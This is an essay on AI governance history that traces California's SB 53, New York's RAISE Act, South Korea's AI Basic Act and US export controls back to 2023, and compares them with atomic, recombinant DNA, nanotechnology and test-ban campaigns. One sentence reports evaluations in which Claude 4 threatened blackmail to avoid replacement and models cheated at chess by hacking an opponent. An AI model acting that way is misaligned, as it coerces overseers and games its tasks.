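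The findings do not mention the Seoul summit, and the idea predates it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, the same month Wiener introduced SB 294, an outline of a law on the safety of advanced models. SB 1047 already required a written safety and security protocol when Wiener introduced it, three months before companies made their promises at Seoul. The duty therefore most likely originated in the work companies and legislators were doing in autumn 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit.

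The Seoul summit made safety frameworks much more common. A dozen companies had published one by the time SB 53 passed, which helped legislators present them as normal practice and weakened any company's claim that they were unworkable. California might have enacted a similar duty without the summit, because SB 1047 already existed. SB 1047 itself is much harder to explain without the events and arguments of 2023.

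SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can sue one that doesn't or that makes a materially false statement about its compliance. A developer that releases a model without publishing the promised test results, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, could now be fined. But the law leaves out the most demanding promise from Seoul, which was to stop if a model's risks could not be kept below the company's own limits. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, and it did not require the company to keep that commitment.

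The computing threshold is easier to trace. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) points out that SB 53 uses the same number as Biden's order. California put that number into a statute eight months after Trump cancelled the order.

People from the 2023 surge also contributed to SB 53, as did others. Its three sponsors were the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, and Encode, a youth organisation concerned with AI. The last two had also sponsored SB 1047, together with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Newsom's advisers were more independent of that campaign. Of the group's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had written about the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

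The material that legislators read drew heavily on what the 2023 surge had produced. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the dangers of frontier models to its members, it quoted the extinction statement and used the three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. This is good evidence that the surge's summits and letters still had some influence in Sacramento two years later, when national leaders had largely stopped talking about the risks.

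The official list of supporters names 48 organisations, more than the list for frontier rules in 2023. The eight opponents were all from business. The supporters include the Future of Life Institute and other groups concerned with catastrophic risk, but also the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's branch of the service employees' union and Common Sense Media. The unions had some reasons of their own, since the bill protected whistleblowers and gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body that would plan CalCompute. Even so, their support shows that unions will back a law on frontier safety when it also offers something to workers.

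### New York copied California

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed the amendment, which replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law.

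In places the two laws are almost identical. The New York Legislature's *S. 8828* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, its computing and revenue thresholds, and its finding that developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. But the original New York bill, *A. 6453*, had also required developers to publish a safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model, so the state's legislators knew these ideas before they copied the final wording. No source on the Act describes anyone proposing it before 2023. Its best-known author, Alex Bores, was a state legislator with a background in computing and was not among those who had briefed heads of government.

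New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, and that New York lets its financial regulator write further rules. Large developers must register, name their main owners and share the cost of supervision. A developer that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day. However, New York's law omits California's protection for whistleblowers.

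By November 2026 New York was hiring people to enforce the RAISE Act. Its financial regulator opened a registration website on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of this and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Developers fund the supervising office, so it should be less exposed to budget cuts than an institute that depends on a minister's support. Illinois has become the third state to pass a frontier-model law, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

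### South Korea joined two projects in one law

South Korean legislators introduced their first bills for a general AI law in 2020, well before the surge, and a subcommittee passed a combined version in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. These early versions were mainly about promoting the industry and making AI trustworthy in uses such as medicine and hiring. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

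Two provisions of the final text fit the agenda of 2023. A company whose system exceeds a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor it for accidents and report the results to the government. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Biden's order. The Act also allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, which gives South Korea's institute the legal basis that Congress had refused to give the American one.

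The Assembly passed the Act seven months after South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, which suggests that the summit helped. But legislators could add these provisions to a law that was already mostly written, and there is little public evidence that people from the British or American networks drafted them. The Act is also lenient on companies. A company that ignores an order to correct its behaviour can be fined, but $20,000 is very little money for a frontier developer. Kraus quotes commentators who called the law "far more innovation-friendly compared to the EU AI Act".

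### Washington stopped two models without a new law

The US government took the most forceful action against a frontier developer, although it had no frontier AI statute. In June 2026, a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

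Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Developers may be free to refuse the tests, but they have seen that the government can take a product off the market. They also have less protection than under a licensing law, which would normally set out what officials must prove and how a company can appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

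The testing framework probably owes something to 2023. That June, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models, and the American institute signed similar agreements in 2024. The later June order extended an arrangement that officials and companies already knew.

Export controls are different, because American governments have used them since the Cold War. In January 2025, Biden's officials wrote a rule that covered the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump's administration abandoned it four months later. The Commerce Department could have acted against Anthropic even without the Bletchley Park summit. The department's testing centre may have helped officials decide which models to worry about, though the secrecy around the framework makes that hard to check.

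### Would these rules exist without 2023?

A sceptic could accept these connections and still think the surge achieved little. The American state laws mostly require disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as a retreat from SB 1047's direct mandates. A developer can meet California's requirements with a weak framework, as long as it publishes and follows that framework. No official has to approve a model before release.

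Disclosure can still be useful. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends it as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A published framework also gives employees and the attorney general something to compare with the company's behaviour. California's Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for this work, a small team to check on some of the world's richest companies. The sceptic is right that these laws demand much less than advocates wanted in 2023, but they demand more than the voluntary commitments did.

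The rules may also be less durable than they look. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove most of its force with a single act. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it can lead to lawsuits and discourage legislators. It had not discouraged many by June 2026, when Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were passing more AI laws, though usually narrower ones than they had first attempted.

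Europe's commitment has wavered as well. Kraus reports that the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law in 2025, and that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in introducing the AI Act. The Commission later proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Leicht doubted in 2024 that the Act would have much reach as Europe's role in AI declined. A developer could escape the Act by leaving the European market, but would lose many customers.

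The sceptic's last argument, that later events explain these laws better than 2023 does, has some merit. The analysis that California's legislators read in 2025 described a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and another in which models cheated at chess by hacking their opponent. Neither result was available at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom also justified signing the bill by citing the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, so federal inaction gave the states a separate reason to legislate.

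But the dates make it hard to attribute the rules mainly to later alarm. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the same month that Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name. The EU published its code of practice in July, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. National leaders were then paying little attention to frontier risk, and the incidents that revived their interest in 2026 had not happened. In December 2024, Leicht had doubted that the efforts of the previous two years had made comprehensive safety laws by 2028 much more likely. SB 53 is too narrow to prove him wrong, but it became law less than ten months later, and it reused a threshold and a safety plan from the earlier California bill that he counted as a failure.

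## What became of earlier technology-risk surges led by elites?

The argument that little was lost after 2023 depends on the assumption that the results of a surge last only while its sponsors hold power and stay interested. Prominent scientists and officials had raised alarms about new technologies before, so we can check what lasting results those alarms had. The table includes the campaign against nuclear testing for contrast, because a frightened public supported its experts.

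| Subject | Height of attention | Main results | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | August 1945 to December 1946 | A plan for international control, and an American law on atomic energy | No international control; the American commission was building bombs |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 to about 1979 | A voluntary moratorium, then federal research guidelines | Looser guidelines, still in use |
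| Nanotechnology | 2000 to about 2004 | A research act, then a voluntary reporting scheme | A large research programme, and later compulsory reporting |
| Nuclear testing | 1954 to 1963 | A treaty against all tests except underground ones | Treaty in force, with many tests underground |

### International control of the atomic bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was urging heads of government to control the atomic bomb more than a year before its first test. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiating before an arms race began. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes".

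The scientists got much further after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby officials and talk to the press. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second most senior official. The committee appointed a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and drafted much of their report.

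The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations, but only with fuel from the authority and under its inspection. The authority would "denature" this fuel by adding another isotope, which was supposed to make it unusable in weapons while still able to generate electricity. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. The authority would also do its own research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

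Denaturing turned out not to work, so part of the plan rested on a technical mistake. The consultants had offered the plan only as "a place to begin", according to the foreword of the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946).

President Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto and wanted the Soviet Union to first allow a survey of its resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Russians had to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Five days after Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet delegate proposed banning the bomb first and discussing enforcement later.

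Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote at the end of December, which amounted to a veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post from June 2026, says the haggling lasted until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Both dates are reasonable, because diplomats kept talking after their governments had given up. Serious attention lasted about 16 months.

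Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several obstacles would have defeated the plan. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly, which they expected to last much longer than it did. Others supported the plan only while it seemed useful in dealing with Moscow. Scientists had little say by then, and Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World* notes that they influenced the highest levels of policy only "briefly".

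The Baruch Plan failed before a hostile successor could abandon it. Truman, who had sent Baruch to the United Nations, was still president when the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952.

The public also contributed to this surge. Public pressure pushed Truman to accept the principle of international control in late 1945, before his secretary of state had sought anything from Moscow in return. But Americans supported the goal much more than the means of achieving it. In October 1945, 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, while only 17% favoured control through the UN Security Council. A month earlier, about 70% had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway.

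The lasting result was a domestic law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. It put a civilian commission in charge of American atomic energy instead of the army. American scientists had spent far more effort on the fight over civilian control than on studying the international plan. Ten years later the commission still existed, but it had built thousands of the weapons that many of those scientists had wanted to put under international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority they had proposed.

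### The guidelines that came from Asilomar

The scientists who made recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources, were the first to worry about it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join other DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters, and to put the result into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed putting the DNA into E. coli.

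*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how a few scientists then turned this worry into policy. Donald Fredrickson had a stake in the story because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued the resulting rules. In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that a new enzyme made it easy to join DNA from different organisms, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who chose six colleagues and met them for one day in April 1974.

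That July the group asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside cells. The group also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

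About 150 biologists attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Berg made the final guest list himself, and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an "elite group". Sixteen journalists came on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. An activist group, Science for the People, wrote to demand a longer moratorium and a role for the public, but the participants did not formally discuss its letter.

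On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement calling for precautions matched to the likely danger of each experiment, including secure laboratories and weakened organisms that could not survive outside them. Only four or five people voted against it the next morning. A day later NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

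The vote at Asilomar ended a ban that the scientists had imposed on themselves. Accepting the rules let them go back to work, so they had a much better reason to agree than Truman and Stalin had in 1946. But James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to lift it without such detailed restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the rules would become law.

NIH published full guidelines on recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976. They sorted laboratories into four levels, from ordinary rooms for harmless organisms to sealed rooms with airlocks and protective clothing. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, researchers followed the guidelines out of professional duty and for fear of losing NIH money. Other federal agencies used their own powers to make the few private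 laboratories in the field comply.

The public joined in only after the scientists had set most of the terms. On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised meeting on banning the research altogether (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, 2015). A ban would have covered Harvard and MIT. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to make NIH complete a full study of the environmental effects first.

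Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, which would mainly have overridden local rules for a limited time. Some members wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists to police themselves, and others preferred to leave the matter to cities and states. None of the bills became law, but members had proposed more kinds of regulation than they could agree on, so the bills' failure is poor evidence of indifference.

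In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted raising the alarm. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes his reply: "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." Attention faded over the next few years as experiments failed to produce the feared epidemics, and Fredrickson's later memoir titles its chapter on 1979 to 1981 "Winding Down". Specialists at a 1977 meeting dismissed the idea that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli could easily become a dangerous germ. NIH eased the rules for that bacterium in January 1979.

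But the guidelines lasted, and the National Library of Medicine still described them as in force after about three decades of research. NIH's advisory committee held its forty-second meeting in February 1990, fifteen years after Asilomar, and its definition of recombinant DNA had not changed since 1976.

NIH's rules looked easy to undo, because NIH could rewrite them without a vote in Congress. They lasted partly because NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. A scientist who thought one rule was too strict could also ask the committee to relax it, rather than attack the whole system. Universities had meanwhile built secure laboratories and set up their own procedures. The American AI testing centre looks just as easy to undo, but it has no grants to withhold from a company that ignores it.

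In 1977, activists and legislators probably helped to keep the guidelines in place by encouraging compliance, because scientists who defied them risked a harsher law or a local ban. That threat explains much less about why the guidelines were still in place in 1990, long after Congress had dropped its general bills on recombinant DNA.

### Nanotechnology and the voluntary reporting scheme

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices on a scale of billionths of a metre. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that tiny self-replicating machines might one day escape human control. He proposed giving up some research. By 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign organisation, was asking for a moratorium on manufactured nanomaterials. In July 2004 two British scientific academies made the more modest recommendation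 to avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment until researchers knew more about them.

By then, Congress had already passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003, mainly to promote the technology. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years. It also provided for a study of possible dangers, including self-replicating machines, but placed no safety duties on companies.

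To address the safety of materials already on sale, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies in January 2008 to report what they knew about the nanomaterials they made or used. The reporting form was optional, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008). Companies could also volunteer to help produce new test data. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to encourage participation.

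By December 2008, 29 companies or associations had submitted information on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to help with new tests. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) judged that the scheme could "be considered successful" but admitted that many of the gaps it was meant to fill remained. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) calculated that the submissions covered less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in commercial production.

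The scheme's coverage looks better when counted by chemical, since companies make many different nanomaterials from the same substance. EPA identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form, and the submissions included 28 of them, or 31%. But companies reported commercial production for only 15 of the 28, and the submissions for the other 13 concerned research.

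The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did more than EPA's new voluntary scheme. The act requires companies to notify EPA before they make a new chemical. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, the agency reviewed more than fifty such notices for nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes. In some cases it required tests, protective equipment for workers or limits on releases. In January 2017, nine years after launching the voluntary scheme, EPA used the same act to require companies to report on the nanomaterials they made.

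The federal research programme was also still spending more than $1 billion a year a decade after the 2003 act. It had defenders in the universities and agencies that received the money, as Patashnik's account of lasting reforms would lead us to expect. Nobody received anything comparable for reporting hazards to EPA. The same wave of interest produced a durable subsidy and a weak safety scheme, so a single verdict on the whole surge would be misleading.

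### When the public was frightened too

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. This gave people reason to worry about the tests themselves as well as a future war. Researchers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest.

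The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The US Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. Expert advocates of atomic control did not come close to such a result in 1946.

Public alarm was only one reason for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October. The treaty also avoided a problem that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because countries could detect open-air tests without sending inspectors onto each other's territory.

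The experts may have been less useful than their number suggests. According to a historian quoted in a reader's comment on Leicht's February 2025 essay, scientists who favoured the ban could gain influence only by accepting nuclear deterrence instead of questioning it. Opponents such as the physicist Edward Teller then used equally impressive credentials to attack the treaty, which damaged scientists' reputation as objective experts. The commenter saw a similar difficulty for AI safety advocates who rely on independent expertise.

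The treaty was still in force ten years later but had not stopped the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before. But fallout from American, Soviet and British tests had largely ended, which removed the harm that had brought many people into the campaign. A mass movement can win a binding treaty and still lose interest before it achieves its larger aim.

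*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points out that governments eventually agreed on rules against testing and spreading nuclear weapons after the Baruch Plan failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises one explanation, which is that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, and both then wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On that account, a change in the two governments' interests mattered more than the persistence of anyone who had campaigned in 1946.

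### Was support thin, or did the danger look smaller?

The recombinant DNA case fits the second explanation best. NIH relaxed its rules for particular organisms as evidence about them accumulated, but kept the committee and the general system. If support had simply collapsed, NIH would probably have dropped the rules regardless of the evidence. The people judging the evidence did have a stake in the outcome. Herbert Boyer, whose talk had prompted the 1973 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and many other scientists wanted cheaper and faster experiments. But decades of research without an epidemic suggest that they were mostly right about the risk.

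Atomic energy fits the first explanation better. The danger grew while attention to international control fell. The combined American and Soviet stockpile rose from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Thin support was only part of the problem, since even a determined American government would have needed Stalin's agreement. Some officials also underestimated the danger. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium and the industry to build a bomb quickly, and secrecy kept better-informed scientists from correcting him. A risk can therefore look smaller because of new evidence or because decision-makers have bad information, and only new evidence is a good reason to relax.

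Nanotechnology is harder to classify because some people feared self-replicating machines and others feared toxic particles. The machines did not appear, and few scientists expected them soon. It remained unclear whether particular particles were toxic, and the EPA wrote in 2009 that it did not have enough information to fully assess the risks. Interest in self-replicating machines may have faded for a good reason, but its decline may also have reduced attention to toxicity.

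Asilomar is the clearest evidence that a surge begun by elites can have lasting effects. It began with a handful of scientists and produced no statute, yet its rules outlasted the public controversy. It also shows that fading attention can be a sign of success, since many people stopped worrying partly because researchers had tested the danger and found it smaller than they had feared. The atomic plan shows that even a prestigious, widely publicized proposal with a president's backing can achieve almost none of its original aim if the governments whose agreement it needs have strong reasons to refuse.

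We can't estimate from these cases how often such surges last. Historians remember Asilomar partly because it worked, and they rarely write books about alarms that led nowhere. Anyone choosing cases today also already knows how they ended. Even if the three elite-led surges were a random sample and only Asilomar counted as a lasting success, one success in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic years as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to learn more from how people made decisions than from the final result.

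Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI also differs from the bomb in that private companies are developing most of it, its uses are spread across the economy, and its risks are harder to see than those of a weapon that had already destroyed two cities. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, for instance by showing why a policy that worked for one technology would fail for the other. Several of those works conclude that a disruptive technology can open "brief windows" for ambitious proposals, most of which fail. Some researchers have applied the 1946 idea of an international authority to AI.

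How a surge is judged also depends heavily on when it is assessed. Three years after the Baruch Plan, efforts at international control had failed and the Soviet Union was about to test a bomb. Three years after Asilomar, the guidelines were still strict and Congress was still considering bills it would never pass. Three years after the fallout of 1954, the campaign against nuclear testing was still six years away from a treaty.
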